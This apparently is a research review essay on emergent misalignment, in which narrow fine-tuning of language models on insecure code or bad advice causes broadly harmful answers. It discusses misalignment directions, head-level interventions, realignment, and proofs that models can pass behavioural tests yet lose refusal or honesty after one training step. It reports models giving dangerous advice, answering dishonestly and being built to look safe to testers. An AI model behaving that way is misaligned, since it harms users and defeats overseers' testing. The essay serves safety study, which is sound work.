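A model can start to behave badly in many situations and still refuse harmful requests. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of ordinary questions, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. When a user complained of being bored, for example, it suggested taking expired medicines. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

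"Emergent Misalignment" compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests but behaved badly elsewhere. The compliant models answered harmful requests but didn't show the same broad misalignment. Each kind of damage can therefore occur largely without the other. A company that tested only refusal could pass a model that advises someone fed up with their husband to hire a hitman.

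Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) makes the best case for a closer connection between refusal and values. It argues that emergent misalignment is the erosion of earlier alignment, which lets the base model's behaviour return. If one shared mechanism supports all good conduct, damage to refusal is a warning that values may be damaged too.

Giordani compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: the base model, the chat model, and the chat model after fine-tuning on insecure code (the "insecure model"). The base and insecure models both gave a fairly high probability to a sample answer about wanting to kill people, while the chat model gave it a much lower probability. Giordani used the average difference between the chat and base models' activations as an "alignment direction". Along this direction, the insecure model matched the chat model in early layers and moved towards the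 base model in later ones. One of the main differences between the chat and base models on insecure code also closely resembled their main difference on toxic text.

But the comparison didn't include a model fine-tuned on secure code. Training on any code might make a chat model more like its base model, since both would produce raw text instead of conversation. The shared direction could also reflect chat training in general, because a chat model differs from its base model in far more than safety.

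Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which had no safety training to erode. The model gave misaligned answers at a high rate after fine-tuning on insecure code, but not after fine-tuning on secure code. They had to put the questions inside a coding task to get usable answers, which made it harder to tell broad misalignment from a tendency to write insecure code. Even so, erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation, and any account based on it would also have to cover why the chat models fine-tuned on insecure code still refused harmful requests.

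Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), rescoring the same answers with a different judge or cutoff can substantially change the measured rate, and the usual tests don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. These problems cast more doubt on the exact rates than on the contrast with refusal, since a general loss of ability wouldn't explain why one model refuses harmful requests but gives bad advice while another does the reverse.

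### A compact value or a compact switch?

The best evidence that values have a location in a model is that very small updates can broadly change its behavior. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. According to Betley and colleagues, misalignment rates reached 40%, and a single rank-one update was enough to cause the effect. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different datasets had very similar "misalignment directions", mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8. Removing such a direction from the activations reduced the misalignment.

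Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on each of the three kinds of advice, then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. Picking five heads at random for each model would produce an average of 0.001 shared heads, though some agreement was likely because the three heads all lie just below the layer where the researchers measured the direction.

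They then had each model write its answers with the output of its top five heads replaced by the original model's output. The table shows the share of answers that were coherent but misaligned.

| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

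The chosen heads clearly matter, although the test used only nine questions and between a quarter and three-fifths of the misaligned answers remained. The evidence also concerns where misalignment can be reduced in three particular fine-tuned models. Haseeb and Tahir didn't repeat the fine-tuning with the heads frozen, so it's unknown whether training would use other heads instead.

A small update with wide effects doesn't have to contain the values it affects. A light switch controls every lamp in a room but contains none of the wiring. Suppose a model has already learned two ways of answering, one helpful and one malicious, and combines them as

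answer = s × helpful + (1 − s) × malicious

Changing s from 1 to 0 alters the answer to every question, even though s contains no information about medicine, marriage or who should rule the world. A rank-one change has only a few thousand numbers, which can select a behavior the model already has but probably can't describe good or bad conduct on every subject.

The best evidence for a switch is that models can behave maliciously with their weights unchanged. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) compared fine-tuning on insecure code with a system prompt telling the model to be evil. On a harm scale from 0 to 100, four fine-tuned models averaged 28 across a broad set of questions, while the prompt alone gave an average of 50. The models therefore already had the knowledge to behave badly, and fine-tuning made them use it without a prompt telling them to.

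Misalignment doesn't seem to depend on a single direction. In an OLMo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code direction from that model instead raised the rate to 15.28%. A developer who guarded the direction found with one dataset could therefore miss the damage from another, or make it worse.

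The effect of fine-tuning also varied between questions. Li, Dai and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each question was from the fine-tuning data. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, closer questions drew more harmful answers, and the rank correlation with distance averaged −0.73. A single switch that affected every question equally wouldn't produce this pattern.

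They add that evil system prompts showed no such pattern, with an average correlation of −0.08, and conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply give the model an evil persona. But the correlations for individual models ranged from −0.66 in OLMo to +0.69 in Gemma. In OLMo, the prompt's correlation was as strong as fine-tuning's, so the contrast is less clear than the average suggests.

### What realignment shows

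If fine-tuning makes a model misaligned through a single change that affects all subjects, further training should be able to reverse that change without teaching good conduct subject by subject. Askin and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned models to give misaligned answers in one setting, such as medical tutoring, and then trained them on aligned answers from another. Almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero.

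An aligned "teacher" model could even reverse the damage using the same misaligned data that had caused it. In this method, called distillation, the student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of copying the text. Suppose a piece of bad advice says that someone with chest pain should "not" see a doctor. Ordinary fine-tuning on that text pushes the probability of "not" towards 100%. If the aligned teacher gives "not" a probability of 2%, distillation on the same text pushes the student towards 2%. Screening the text alone is therefore not enough to predict what a model will learn, because that also depends on the training target.

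Aligned teachers restored students almost to the original models' level of alignment, while misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference. If so, narrow fine-tuning had left much of that training in place, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment had simply eroded.

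Realignment doesn't prove that fine-tuning flipped a compact switch. Distillation gives the student information about thousands of possible next words at every step, which could be enough to rebuild a damaged mechanism. The speed of recovery isn't reliable evidence either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a handful of aligned examples seemed to realign models almost at once, but this was largely due to answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

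A realigned model can behave well without having returned to its original state. Huang and colleagues realigned misaligned models with harmless data, then trained them again on misaligned examples. The misalignment returned within a few steps, and it returned faster in models that had been more misaligned the first time.

### Would protecting a location protect values?

Some results are encouraging. Betley and colleagues cite work in which suppressing misaligned activations during fine-tuning substantially reduced emergent misalignment. GuardSpace blocks a fine-tuning update's effect on a set of harmful prompts, and it also kept refusal largely intact on harmful prompts outside that set.

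Extending a defence like GuardSpace from refusal to values would be hard, because the method needs a set of prompts on which to preserve the model's behaviour, and nobody can list every situation in which a model's values matter. Emergent misalignment appears even on ordinary questions about boredom, money or dinner parties. If the defence blocked changes to the model's behaviour on all ordinary text, there would be little left for the customer to train.

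Layer freezing's failures to protect refusal are better evidence about values than its successes. If a model's values include declining to help with serious harm, losing refusal means losing at least one of them. But a defence that preserves refusal may have protected nothing else, as the insecure-code models show. In the failed attempts, the damage moved to unfrozen layers, but this doesn't prove that honesty or concern for users would be equally hard to protect. Finding out would require freezing a candidate region, repeating the narrow fine-tuning, and testing the model's behaviour across many subjects.

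### Checking that values will last

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testing a model's answers alone, however many questions are asked, cannot guarantee good behaviour after one further training step. Their proof uses the fact that models with different weights can compute exactly the same function but respond differently to training.

Two tiny models show how. Each multiplies two weights to get a refusal score, and refuses when the score is above 0.5. Model A has weights of 1 and 1, and model B has weights of 10 and 0.1, so both score 1 and behave identically. Suppose a training step on harmless data happens to push the score down. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other. With a step size of 0.01, the results are:

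| Model | Weights before | Score before | Weights after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 |
| B | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 9.999 and 0 | 0 |

Model A still refuses, but model B now complies. No test of their answers before the update could have told them apart.

Bakman and colleagues then trained language models to behave well only until their next update. They compared these fragile models with the originals before and after a single training step on harmless data. The table gives the percentage of answers to AdvBench's harmful requests that Llama Guard rated safe.

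| Model | Before | After Alpaca step | After Dolly step | After maths step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 85.2 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the original. The method also worked for honesty. A fragile Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9% to 6.2% after one fine-tuning step on Alpaca, because it started giving dishonest answers.

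The formal standard in the proof is very strict because it requires good behaviour after a step of any size, and a large enough step can break any model. The experiments used a more ordinary step, which barely affected the original Llama model. When Bakman and colleagues made the step ten times smaller, their method no longer worked. They don't claim that normal training produces such extreme fragility.

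Milder versions occur without anyone planning them. Guo and colleagues' two Llama models had different amounts of extra refusal training. Both refused every harmful test request, but fine-tuning on the same hundred harmless examples damaged one much more than the other. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' models had matching scores but relearned old behaviour at different speeds.

A tester therefore has to do more than ask the model questions to find out whether its values will last. The tester could inspect the weights, but nobody yet knows which features would guarantee stable values. The tester could also fine-tune copies of the model and test them again, on honesty and ordinary advice as well as refusal. This gives direct evidence, but only about updates similar to those tried. For example, a tester who checked the fragile Llama model with only the maths update would have seen 92.3% of its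 answers rated safe and would probably have passed it.
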